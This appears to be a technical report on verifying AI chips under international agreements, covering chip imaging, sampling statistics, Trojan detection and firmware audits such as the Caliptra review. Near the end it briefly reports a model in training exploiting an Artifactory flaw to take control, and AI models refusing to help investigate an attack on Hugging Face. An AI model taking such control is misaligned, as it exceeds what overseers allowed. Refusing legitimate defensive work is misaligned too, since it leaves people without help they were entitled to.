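### X-ray imaging in an ordinary laboratory

An audit laboratory might not get regular time at a synchrotron, and would have to send its specimens away. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has built inside a modified electron microscope. The electron beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the sample and produces X-rays from a spot less than 100 nm wide. The circuit is only about ten micrometres from that spot and the detector is 256 mm away, so the circuit's shadow is magnified around 25,000 times without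 a lens.

The team imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, compared with more than 200 hours with the previous detector. The resolution was 75 to 80 nm, enough to show wires 160 nm wide. They found that less than two hours of data would have given a comparable image, and they expect their next experiment to double the resolution.

This is a large improvement for a laboratory instrument but far from what an accelerator requires. The lowest wires in advanced chips are only tens of nanometres apart. Even at the present resolution, imaging a volume the size of the accelerator die would take about 7,700 years at the ten-hour pace, or 1,500 at the two-hour pace. The preparation also rules out further use of the chip, because the team thinned the sample to six circuit layers, ground its silicon to 8.6 micrometres and coated it with platinum.

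Commercial X-ray scanners need less preparation, but their typical resolution is 300 nm to one micrometre, according to Fonseca and colleagues. A laboratory could use one to check a package's internal connections.

### Looking through the back with infrared light

Infrared inspection is fast and cheap and leaves the chip working, but it doesn't show fine detail. The method in Huang's *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) works because silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm, where an ordinary camera sensor still responds weakly. Huang removed the camera's infrared filter and lit the back of the chip with 1,070 nm light, which passed through the silicon and reflected off the lowest layers of metal back to the camera. The signal is about a hundred times weaker than in visible light, but an exposure of several seconds compensates.

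The method works on chips already soldered to a board if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Huang demonstrated it on a touchscreen controller from older iPhones and on a 55 nm processor. His bunniestudios post on the work, *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, shows how to convert a camera that costs about $180. Commercial instruments that take higher-resolution images through the back of a chip cost six or seven figures.

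The wavelength of the light limits the detail to about one micrometre. A typical logic gate on a 28 nm chip is 0.8 micrometres tall, so gates blur into a texture whose brightness gives only a hint of what is there. Larger structures are clear enough for an inspector to count the memory blocks, data converters, oscillators, and input and output circuits. Huang expects that an inspector could measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns even on chips below 10 nm.

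These features are enough to reveal a different die in a correctly labeled package, an unannounced die revision, or an added or missing block. Under an agreement on AI computing, they could also reveal that an owner had replaced a security chip with an imitation, unless the imitation copied the original's layout.

Huang's method cannot expose the backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues designed, because swapping two or three cells changes nothing on the scale of a micrometre. It would also miss changes to the doping, and Huang notes that ptychography would too. Huang proposes combining infrared imaging with a self-test built into the chip. A Trojan might contain extra circuitry that feeds the test the right answers, but if the test mixes in enough data from the chip's normal operation, that circuitry has to store a lot and so becomes large enough to photograph. Huang estimates that a few bits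 would suffice at 28 nm and that smaller nodes would need more. This estimate comes from a rough calculation, not an experiment, and the approach works only if the chip's designer has planned for inspection.

An accelerator would be harder to photograph than a phone chip. The inspector would have to remove the cooling equipment and any lid over the dies, and would see only the nearest die in each stack of memory. If the chip has power wiring on its back, the inspector would see little else. But where the silicon is accessible, the work is quick. At Huang's finest resolution, an image of an 814 mm² die would have about 640 million pixels, which a 20-megapixel camera could capture in a few dozen frames.

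### What a laboratory could certify about a chip in use

A laboratory could use infrared imaging to certify that an installed accelerator has the expected die, with its large blocks in the right places. It would need a trusted reference image, which could come from a specimen that it later delayered. Inspectors could image the same chip again years later to check whether anyone had replaced the die. An ordinary X-ray could also show the die's size and the position of any wires connecting it to the package. Neither method could show that the logic matches the design files or reveal which keys and firmware the chip holds.

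A laboratory could use ptychography to certify the wiring and transistor structure of a small region, but only on a specimen that will not return to service. Laminography would still have an advantage over delayering where two governments distrust each other's laboratories, because both laboratories could scan the same piece of silicon. Even if researchers find a way to scan a chip without thinning it, the owner will still have to send it to a synchrotron and back. Huang warns that someone could tamper with it on the way, so an inspector would have to accompany it or seal it.

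The verifier could instead depend less on the accelerator. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping the most advanced chips outside the trusted part of the system. Huang considers infrared imaging well suited to small chips that hold keys. A separate security processor, like the one Petrie and Aarne propose, could have large features, a built-in self-test and an exposed back, so inspectors could photograph every unit where it is installed.

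## What a few opened chips show about the rest

A laboratory can open a sample of chips and use what it finds to draw conclusions about the thousands that stay in service. How much the sample can show about the rest depends mostly on how many chips an adversary would have to alter.

### How many chips to open

Suppose that someone has altered a fraction p of a large fleet, and that opening an altered chip always reveals the alteration. A chip picked at random is then sound with probability 1 − p, and n chips picked at random are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one altered chip is therefore:

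1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, the laboratory needs to open 29 chips if the share of altered chips, p, is 10%, 299 if p is 1%, and 2,995 if p is 0.1%. For small p, the number needed is approximately 3 divided by p. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. In a fleet of 1,000 chips with ten altered, the laboratory would need to open 258 chips instead of 299.

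If a laboratory opens 299 chips from a fleet of 100,000 and finds none altered, it can say that a fleet with 1,000 or more altered chips would have failed the test at least 95% of the time, but a few hundred altered chips could still be in service.

Inspection can also miss an alteration. If the laboratory notices the alteration with probability d when it opens an altered chip, pd replaces p, and the chance of detecting at least one altered chip falls to 1 − (1 − pd)^n. The table gives the number of chips the laboratory must open for 95% confidence.

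| Share of fleet altered | d = 1 | d = 0.7 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

A laboratory can therefore tolerate a moderate miss rate. Puschner and colleagues found seven of ten changes at 28 nm, and a laboratory with that success rate would need less than 50% more chips than one that missed nothing. But the formula assumes that misses are random, so that a change overlooked in one chip may be found in the next. Some misses recur in every chip. For example, a via comparison cannot detect a swap between two cell types with identical via maps, so d is zero and opening more chips does not help.

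The chips are a modest expense for a government. At $30,000 for an H100, the price used in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 299 chips cost about $9 million and 2,995 cost about $90 million. Microscope time is the bigger problem. At the rate Puschner and colleagues achieved at 28 nm, imaging 5 mm² of security circuitry on each of 299 chips would take one microscope a little over six years. Imaging the transistor layer of one whole accelerator die from each chip would take more than 1,000 years.

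### Changes to every chip and changes to one

A change in the masks appears in every die that the foundry prints with them, so p is 100% and inspectors can find the change by examining a single chip well. Examining a few more helps them separate real changes from dust, which falls in a different place on each chip. A small sample is therefore enough to detect changes in the masks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips match the agreed design.

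An attacker could evade a small sample by altering only some of the chips. A foundry could prepare a second set of masks and use it for only some of the wafers, so the laboratory should take specimens from every production batch. Small security chips can also be altered selectively because one mask holds many copies, whereas an accelerator die is so large that a mask has room for only one. If a mask held 100 copies and the attacker altered one, only 1% of the chips would carry the change, and the laboratory would have to open 299 chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

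Changing the masks may also be hard to keep secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an interviewee with chip manufacturing experience who said that many people in the company would by default know of a change to an existing chip's masks, because the process involves software-enforced approvals, a paper trail and several layers of sign-off. This is in tension with Dorschel and colleagues' concern that one person with access to the files could swap a few cells, but the interviewee was describing the standard process, which such a person would try to avoid. A government that controlled the foundry could order the sign-offs, but each person involved would be a potential whistleblower.

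Mask changes are easy to find, which also allows a shortcut. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes speeding up delayering by taking many copies of a chip, grinding each down to a different layer and scanning them all at once. The resulting composite gives a fair picture of the design the foundry printed, but because every layer comes from a different chip, it could easily miss a change confined to one of them.

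A change made after fabrication, such as a part added to a board, can affect just one unit. If one chip in a fleet of 100,000 is altered, opening 299 gives a 0.3% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the laboratory would have to destroy 95,000 chips.

Harack and colleagues base a general objection on this. They write that there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a state that has tested dozens of chips still has no guarantee that the others lack backdoors. They are right that no sample short of the whole fleet could provide that guarantee. But they add that how much this matters depends on the threat. If a violation requires physical changes to a broad array of hardware, random inspection may constrain it considerably. If a single altered device is enough, they consider inspection of finished chips hopeless. Their example is a device that lets an outsider into a trusted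 group of AI chips, where it could read large amounts of unencrypted sensitive data.

Sampling helps a verifier more than a buyer who fears espionage, because a verifier is usually looking for large-scale violations, while a single altered server may harm the buyer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) accordingly aims only to verify, under its hypothetical treaty, that "not many" of the advanced AI chips at reported locations lack the required features.

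### How many chips a secret training run needs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that an accelerator's firmware save a record of the AI model in its memory at random times, and that inspectors later check the records on a random sample of chips. To hide a large training run, an owner would have to tamper with the recording on every chip involved, and the inspectors would also look for signs of tampering.

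The size of the training run sets the smallest share of the fleet that the owner has to use:

share = H ÷ (a × T × C)

H is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, a is how many of them one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips the owner has. The chance that a chip has saved at least one record takes the place of d. With one record every ten days on average and inspections covering 30 days, that chance is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%.

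Shavit's table includes a run of about 10^25 operations, which would occupy 314 H100s for a year. If the owner had 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to check 771 a year for a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. A run 13 times larger would require 60 checks a year, because it would use more of the owner's chips. If the owner had ten million chips, the number of checks would rise in proportion, to about 77,200 a year for the smaller run and 6,020 for the larger one.

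The owner gains little by changing the schedule. Using fewer chips for longer makes each round of inspections less likely to include one of them, but it also exposes them to more rounds. Shavit found that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its original length lowered the chance of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection, since the same number of records ends up on more chips. A government could instead divide a run among several companies, each contributing a small part of its fleet. Shavit proposes treating all the fleets as one, which requires far more inspections.

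Shavit estimated that in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a 10^25-operation training run anywhere would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Better chips and more efficient training methods would increase the number of inspections needed for a model of any given ability, because its owner would need fewer chips to train it.

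These inspections leave the chip intact. An inspector would confirm its serial number, read its records and check for tampering. If every inspection meant delayering, the programme would destroy 2.3% of the world's AI chips each year, which would cost around $7 billion even at the H100's price. Shavit's figures are therefore realistic only if inspectors can recognise tampering from the outside. Shavit argues that most physical attacks cause damage that would be nearly impossible to hide, especially if the package has tamper-evident features. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about d rather than a measured rate. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, they would need about twice as many inspections.

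### An honest sample

The arithmetic works only if every chip in the fleet has the same chance of selection. A prover who picks the chips, or who learns which ones the verifier wants before declaring the fleet, can make sure that those chips are clean. The prover should therefore declare the whole fleet before the verifier draws the sample. If the prover suspects the verifier of targeting particular machines, each side can submit a sealed random number, and the two numbers together can determine the draw.

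Inspectors also learn nothing from a sample about chips missing from the list. Shavit proposes an international directory of chip owners that starts at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nm or below, so counting what they produce may be feasible. Each wafer would travel under supervision to the firms that cut and package it, and each chip to its owner. If anything disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible.

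The verifier also has to guard the selected chips from the draw until the laboratory opens them. An owner with an altered chip on the list will want to swap it for a sound one or report it lost. False reports of loss are a serious threat to the method. If 1% of the fleet is altered, a sample of 299 contains three altered chips on average, so an owner who can explain away three missing chips will often escape detection. Accelerators do break down, which makes the excuse believable. The simplest rule is that owners must keep broken chips and surrender them on request, and the verifier counts any missing chip as altered. Shavit proposes that the loss of a large number of chips trigger an investigation.

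The laboratory needs an identifier that is hard to copy to confirm that it has received the right chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors compare unique identifiers with declared inventories, but Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers will not stop a determined adversary. A secret key stored in the chip is better, but someone could extract it and load it into another device.

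Scher and Thiergart's other option is a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations. For example, the circuit might send a signal along two paths designed to be the same length and record which arrives first. The result varies from chip to chip because no two pairs of paths come out exactly alike. An inspector can record a chip's responses to a set of such challenges at the factory, then repeat some of them years later to check that it is the same chip. Because the responses come from the silicon itself, the chip doesn't need to store a key that someone could read out. Scher and Thiergart expect robust chip identification to take one to three years to develop. They note that many AI chips already have some version of it, though nobody knows how well these versions would withstand an attack.

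Such an identifier shows that a chip is the same piece of silicon as before, but not that it has the same circuit as its neighbour, which Harack and colleagues say nobody can prove.

### Comparing the rest with the opened chips

The laboratory can still measure the chips that it leaves intact. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) proposes taking a few chips from a batch and recording their side channels, the physical traces that a circuit leaves as it works, such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. The laboratory then opens those chips to check that they are authentic. Their measurements become a fingerprint for the whole family, and a statistical test shows whether each remaining chip fits it. Without opening those few chips, the laboratory could include a Trojan present in every chip as part of the fingerprint.

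This partly solves the problem of the single altered unit, since a laboratory could measure every chip in a fleet. But sound chips also differ from one another, because the small manufacturing variations that make a physical unclonable function possible also give every chip slightly different power use and timing. Making the test stricter to catch more Trojans therefore also raises more false alarms. Accelerators are harder to test this way because makers often switch off faulty blocks before sale, so two sound chips may have different blocks running.

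According to *Hardware Trojans II* (2018), lecture notes from the University of New Mexico, a measurement of current takes in a large region of the chip, whereas the delay along a path depends only on the components on that path. Timing can therefore reveal smaller changes. In *Practical measurements of data path delays for IP authentication & integrity verification*, Exurville, Fournier and colleagues measured the delay for each bit of an encryption circuit on a programmable chip by disturbing its clock. They concluded that the delays form a fingerprint that can expose an added Trojan. An accelerator has far more paths than a small encryption circuit, and a laboratory would need the maker's help to reach most of them.

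*Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports the best published error rates, using a different technique. The team sent a radio signal at a chip and analysed the reflection, which changes as the transistors switch. They used one chip to learn the reflection of a sound circuit and tested the method on nine others. It flagged every measurement from a circuit with a Trojan and none from a sound one, even when the Trojan was dormant and therefore much harder to detect.

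That result is striking, but nine chips are a small sample. By the same formula used for opened chips, a method with a false-alarm rate of 28% would still have a 5% chance of raising no alarm on nine sound chips. Even a 1% rate would produce about 1,000 suspects in a fleet of 100,000, and opening them all would destroy $30 million worth of H100s. A laboratory would do better to remeasure the suspects and open only those that stand out every time, along with a separate random sample in case the attacker had designed the change to pass the test.

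The other limit is the size of the Trojan. Experiments that compared electromagnetic emissions from programmable chips running small encryption circuits had detection rates above 95%, but the Trojans added more than 1 or 2% to the circuit. One per cent of a Rubin die is about 1.7 billion transistors. Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor that requires swapping two or three cells, so a measurement of the whole die would almost certainly miss it.

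Electrical comparison can miss a very small change, but such a change would normally come from the masks, so opening a few chips is enough to look for it. Someone who tampers with a single finished unit is more likely to replace a die or add a component, and electrical comparison has a reasonable chance of finding changes that large. Neither method can detect that a contractor has kept a copy of a chip's secret key, because copying the key doesn't change the chip.

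## Reviewing the firmware that runs on the chip

An auditor who has opened enough chips to trust their circuits still has to examine the firmware. Firmware controls which of the chip's features are active, which commands it accepts and what it reports about itself, and the maker can replace it years after delivery. A review can start from the human-readable source code or from the binary, the machine instructions compiled from it. NVIDIA's H100 shows how far outsiders can get with only part of the source code and little documentation.

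### How an H100 starts

When an H100 starts, each control processor's firmware must pass a check before it runs. Gu and colleagues based their account of the order of these checks partly on a post by an NVIDIA engineer on the company's developer forum. On some boards, a separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor. That processor's boot ROM, a small program fixed in the silicon, also checks this firmware.

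The driver on the host computer then delivers the firmware for the GPU System Processor in two parts, a first-stage loader and a main program called the resource manager. It places both in unprotected memory and sends the Foundation Security Processor the loader's location, along with signatures and hashes (short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file). The Foundation Security Processor copies the loader, checks NVIDIA's signature and lets it run. The loader then copies the resource manager into the GPU's own memory, checks it and starts it. An attacker who controls the host could alter either part before it is copied, but the altered part should fail its check.

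According to the forum post, the GPU System Processor then starts the Secure Processor, but Gu and colleagues could not observe this step because it happens inside the GPU. Driver code for Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, suggests that the Secure Processor can start the GPU System Processor instead.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and that hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. A signature shows that NVIDIA approved the firmware, but not what the firmware does. The signature check also prevents an auditor from loading a modified version that records its own activity.

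| Component | Main job | What an outsider can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor | Checks the loader for the GPU System Processor | Behaviour only; the firmware is closed |
| GPU System Processor | Sets up the GPU and manages its resources | Signed binaries supplied with the driver |
| Secure Processor | Checks and decrypts incoming data, wipes memory | Behaviour only; the firmware is closed |
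| Kernel drivers on the host | Deliver firmware and pass commands to the GPU | Source code |
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | Run customers' programs on the GPU | Binaries |
| nvTrust | Helps customers check the GPU's attestation | Source code |

Gu and colleagues describe the firmware images for the GPU System Processor as signed and do not mention encryption. An outsider can read and analyse a signed binary unless it is also encrypted.

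### Learning from the traffic

Gu and colleagues mainly observed what passed between the host and the GPU. They added logging to the open-source drivers to see which control processor handled each request. NVIDIA's CUDA driver is closed-source, so they gave it a modified copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library, and recorded which keys the driver requested. They identified 1,588 types of command from NVIDIA's development kit.

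This let them map six routes that data takes between the host and the GPU, and find several weaknesses. For example, the Secure Processor wipes memory before another customer can use it, but the signal that wiping has finished is unprotected, so a hostile operator could tamper with it. They also noticed that newer drivers had a separate key for signing the wiping commands, while earlier drivers used the same key for other work too. The newer drivers also had a second new key that was unused. Gu and colleagues guessed that NVIDIA meant to encrypt the commands later, but they could not check.

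The largest gap was on the route that CUDA uses to carry customers' data and programs. Gu and colleagues rated its security as unknown and offered only "reasoned speculation" about how it works. They also could not read the firmware inside the control processors. Watching traffic can reveal a badly protected function that is in use, but not a hidden function that produces no traffic until someone triggers it.

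### Reading source code and reading binaries

A source-code reviewer first reads the design documents and lists what the firmware has to protect and where outside data can enter. The reviewer then follows that data through the code, looking for missing checks, memory errors, misused encryption and debugging functions that should have been removed before release. The work requires people who know the programming language, cryptography and the hardware. Meaningful names and comments make the code much easier to follow, though comments can also mislead.

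Source review misses changes made after the source code is written. A compiler can remove a check as unnecessary, a build setting can turn on a debugging function, or someone can add code to the binary. The reviewer also has to take the hardware's behaviour largely on trust. If the source writes a number to an undocumented register, the reviewer can see the instruction without knowing its effect.

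To reverse engineer firmware, an analyst obtains the binary, identifies the type of processor it runs on, and uses a decompiler to turn the machine instructions into approximate source code. The H100's control processors use RISC-V, an openly documented instruction set, which makes this step easier. The original names and comments are usually gone, so the analyst must infer what each part does from the data it handles and the commands it responds to. Running the firmware in a simulator can help, as can comparing two releases to find what an update changed.

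Reverse engineering firmware takes longer than reviewing its source code, and fewer people can do it well, but reverse engineers work from the code that the chip runs. They cannot examine firmware that they cannot extract or decrypt, and they seldom learn why a piece of code is there. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, device assessments used to depend mostly on reverse engineering, and the industry is moving towards reviewing source code with the maker's cooperation. IOActive sells such reviews, but they make sense where the maker is willing. An auditor who does not trust the maker also needs some reverse engineering, at least to check parts of the binary against the source.

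### Tying the source to the chip

A maker could show the auditor clean source code and ship a binary built from something else, so reviewing the source establishes nothing about a shipped chip unless something links the source to the binary, such as a reproducible build. For a reproducible build, the maker hands over the source, the exact compiler version and all the settings. The auditor compiles the source on a separate computer and compares the result with the shipped binary, bit by bit. The auditor leaves the maker's signature out of the comparison because recreating it would require the private key.

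Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. A compiler may record the date or a folder name in the binary, or process files in a different order each time. The maker has to remove these differences because the auditor cannot ignore them when changing a few bytes can be enough to disable a security check. Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment had access to the company's source code and still struggled for years to match it to the binaries in use.

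Even if the auditor's binary matches the maker's exactly, a compromised compiler could have inserted the same hidden code into both. The auditor can reduce this risk by rebuilding the compiler from source with an unrelated compiler.

The boot ROM needs a different check because it is part of the silicon. A reproducible build gives the auditor the bits the ROM should contain. A laboratory can then delayer a specimen and compare them with the physical pattern, if the ROM's design makes the bits visible. For firmware loaded at startup, the auditor has to rely on attestation to learn which version an installed chip is running.

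A review may no longer apply after an update, since the new binary may differ from the reviewed one in any respect. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that owners of H100-generation chips who install firmware version 1.8.0 cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. Makers commonly block such downgrades so that attackers cannot reinstall a version with known flaws. But if a laboratory had reviewed only 1.7.1, an owner who had updated could not return to the reviewed version. A review of one model's firmware may not apply to another model either, as NVIDIA specifies different minimum versions for the H100, the H20 and the H800.

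Parties to an agreement could freeze the firmware to avoid repeated reviews, but then every flaw discovered later would remain in the chips. It would be safer to let the maker issue updates and have the laboratory review the changes before anyone installs them. That requires a standing team and a deadline for urgent repairs.

### A shared system for firmware reviews

The data-centre industry already has a programme for independent firmware reviews. Microsoft and Google developed it with the Open Compute Project, a nonprofit through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware. Before the programme started, cloud companies often commissioned their own audits when buying equipment. The Open Compute Project pointed out that few customers saw the results and nobody caught problems introduced by later updates.

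The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), or S.A.F.E., sets rules for firmware reviews. A device maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list. A technical committee decides who goes on the list, mainly by judging sample reports. New reviewers have a one-year probation, after which each approval lasts one to three years. The maker must not control the reviewer, and the reviewer must have no ties to a firm that sells vulnerabilities or ways to exploit them. A customer may accept a reviewer chosen by the maker, but a rival government probably would not.

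The review begins with a threat model, a document that sets out what the device must protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do and where they could get in. If the maker has none, the reviewer writes it. The maker and the reviewer then choose among three scopes, each of which adds to the one before:

- Scope 1 covers the design and the source code, including the boot ROM. The reviewer also lists sensitive functions, such as remote updates, debugging tools and commands that need no password.
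- Scope 2 covers the boundaries between parts of the device that should not trust each other, such as a security processor and the main system.
- Scope 3 covers physical attacks. The reviewer looks at whether the chip withstands glitches, which are brief disturbances that make a processor skip or misread an instruction, and whether its power use or emissions reveal its keys.

A maker can apply different scopes to different parts of a chip. The Open Compute Project gives the example of a processor with scope 3 for its root of trust and scope 2 for its application cores. The same division would suit an accelerator under an agreement on AI computing, where the root of trust is an obvious target for the owner. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe a recent test of this kind in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*. Their team tried to get past a device's startup checks by inducing faults, and showed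 in a short time that such attacks were plausible.

After the maker has had a chance to fix the problems, the reviewer tests the fixes and writes two reports. The detailed one goes to the maker and usually stays confidential. The short one is a signed, machine-readable file that identifies the firmware by its hash, summarises the scope of the review and gives each vulnerability a severity score. There is no pass or fail grade, and Kondziela and colleagues explain that the short report gives assurance only that a review took place using a common approach. The reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if the maker has withheld too much information.

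The maker decides whether to publish the short report and can delay it, typically by up to 90 days, while it fixes a serious flaw. A missing report is hard to interpret, because the maker may never have commissioned a review or may have disliked the result.

The hash lets a customer check that a firmware file is the version named in the report. It does not prove that the file was built from the reviewed source code, and S.A.F.E. does not require a reproducible build. IOActive says reviewers also check whether the maker's build process is secure, but a customer still has to trust the maker and the reviewer that the file came from that code. A treaty laboratory could adopt most of S.A.F.E. and also require a reproducible build.

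In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added a list of security requirements called S.O.L.I.D. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, accelerators must have a root of trust protected against induced faults and side-channel attacks. Their firmware must block downgrades and use signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer explains whether it is secure anyway, so the reviews still end without a verdict.

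### What thirty days of review found in Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into their products. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to review version 0.9 under S.A.F.E. in August and September 2023. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023) presents the full results publicly, giving outsiders an unusually detailed view of a firmware review.

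Two consultants, supported by two colleagues, spent 30 person-days reviewing Caliptra's boot ROM, the first program it loads and the main firmware. They found 26 vulnerabilities, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023). Many had little effect or could only make the device stop working. The most serious, in the boot ROM, let another part of the same chip interfere with the hardware that calculates hashes, so that Caliptra would approve a clean firmware file but run a malicious one. Every later check depends on this approval being sound.

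Other flaws affected the records that Caliptra keeps of the firmware it has measured. In one case, changing one component's record could alter the measurements used for another, so a chip might have misreported its firmware. Caliptra's developers fixed all the reported flaws within weeks. The consultants found one more flaw when they returned in October to test the fixes.

Kisliakov and colleagues also stated what they had not covered. The developers wrote Caliptra in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors except in sections marked "unsafe". The firmware had hundreds of these sections, too many for the consultants to examine fully, so they concentrated on the ones an attacker could reach from outside. They consulted the hardware design when needed, but a full review of it was outside their scope.

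The consultants' criticism of Caliptra's defences against glitches is especially relevant to a chip in its owner's hands. The software protected only the functions that programmers had marked, and they had not marked some critical ones. After the consultants delivered their first draft, Google proposed protecting two more functions. The consultants compared this approach to "playing whack-a-mole" and considered sensors in the silicon a stronger defence.

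The exercise shows that a short review of a small, well-designed component can find serious flaws that its developers missed. Conditions were nearly ideal, because the code was open source and the developers wanted to fix the problems. Reviewing an accelerator's complete firmware would take far longer. Later releases should need less work, because the reviewer can concentrate on the changes. IOActive expects follow-up reviews to take 75–90% less effort on code. For a component like Caliptra, that would be about 3 to 7.5 person-days per release, assuming all 30 days of the original review were spent reading code.

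### Which accelerators have a public report

AMD's MI300X has the best claim to a published review among data-centre accelerators. In October 2023, Microsoft's *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) announced that AMD was one of the first companies to "prototype" publishing a short report, on the MI300X line. The word "prototype" leaves open whether AMD ever published a final report on the firmware that customers received. AMD launched the chip that December, so an audit announced in October must have covered early firmware.

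The firmware has changed considerably since then. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6008, February 2025* (2025) describes a flaw affecting the MI300X in AMD's security processor that let an attacker with high privileges write to memory outside their control. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) covers flaws in a management controller, which customers had to fix by updating the GPU's firmware. These flaws may or may not have been in the version audited in 2023. AMD (2025) and AMD (2026) are release notes for two later versions of the chip's firmware. S.A.F.E. requires a review of every production version, and a customer could learn little about today's firmware from a 2023 report.

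NVIDIA does not appear to have published a S.A.F.E. report on any of its data-centre GPUs, although it helped found Caliptra. The H100 has a certificate under FIPS 140, a government standard for encryption products, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Such certificates show that a product meets a fixed list of requirements, not that all its firmware has been searched for flaws.

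Public reports are easier to find for other data-centre equipment. The memory maker SK hynix published one for a solid-state drive, and the server firmware maker AMI published two in 2024. These reports also matter to an accelerator audit because the H100 gets its firmware and commands from the host computer.

### What AI has changed

AI can now do part of the work that the Caliptra consultants had no time for. A model can read every unsafe section, follow data through a large program and write a test to check whether a suspected flaw is real. IOActive reports that the Open Compute Project will require AI-assisted review in S.A.F.E. from 1 January 2027, with human experts sorting the results.

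AI can find serious flaws in software. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how a model that OpenAI was training found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that distributes software packages, and used it to take control. It also describes how Google's Chrome team has automated much of its work finding and fixing flaws. The number of fixes rose sharply, and one of the flaws had been in the browser for 13 years.

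Nanos and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis then looked for the same effect across the industry by counting CVEs, the public identifiers given to known vulnerabilities. Entries for NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software have surged since capable coding models became available. But the researchers think the more likely cause is that the companies are changing this software faster and more people are using it. They add that programmers may even be introducing new flaws with AI.

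Elsewhere the results mostly showed little change. The researchers expected a jump in three widely used open-source packages, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, but found none. The change in fixes to the Linux kernel was not statistically significant. They found a significant rise among members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, compared with similar organisations outside it. They warn that members have a reason to advertise their fixes, and that running as many tests as they did will eventually produce a significant result by chance.

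CVE counts are a weak measure of what AI can do for an audit. They depend on how quickly people can check and publish discoveries, and Nanos and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be unable to keep up. The counts also mostly cover host software rather than firmware on the chip, and they do not measure how well AI analyses binaries. A laboratory could measure that by planting flaws in firmware, compiling it and counting how many its AI tools and analysts find, much as Puschner and colleagues did with chip layouts.

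The spread of these tools also makes it less useful to keep flaws secret. If one reviewer's model can find a flaw, someone else's probably can too, so withholding a report for 90 days may leave chips exposed to people who already know about the flaw. A laboratory will have to plan for faster repairs and therefore more firmware updates to review.

The lab will also have to choose its AI models carefully. A chip maker may refuse to let its source code leave a secure room, which would rule out models that run on another company's servers. Downloadable models can run inside the room, and Nanos and colleagues note that these models are improving on security tests. They may also be less likely to refuse the work. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an attack on its systems in July 2026, Anthropic's models refused to assist, and the company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

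### Accidental flaws and hidden functions

Firmware review is mostly a search for mistakes. Showing that a maker has hidden nothing is much harder, because the auditor would have to explain everything the firmware can do. The Open Compute Project acknowledges part of this difficulty in its rules for choosing reviewers, saying that documenting the lack of a vulnerability takes significantly more work than showing that one exists.

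A chipmaker could also disguise a deliberate backdoor as a mistake. There is no sign that anyone planted the serious flaw in Caliptra's boot ROM, but a planted flaw would have worked just as well for an attacker and could have looked the same in the code. An auditor can usually report what a flaw would allow, but not whether someone intended it.

Two teams working separately can estimate how many accidental flaws remain. If the first team finds a flaws, the second finds b, and c of them are the same, the estimated total is:

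total = a × b ÷ c

Suppose a second team had examined the same version of Caliptra and found 20 flaws, including 13 of the first team's 26. The estimate would be 40 flaws in total, of which the teams would have found 33, leaving about seven undiscovered. But the formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the estimate too low, and someone planting a flaw would choose one that both teams were likely to miss.

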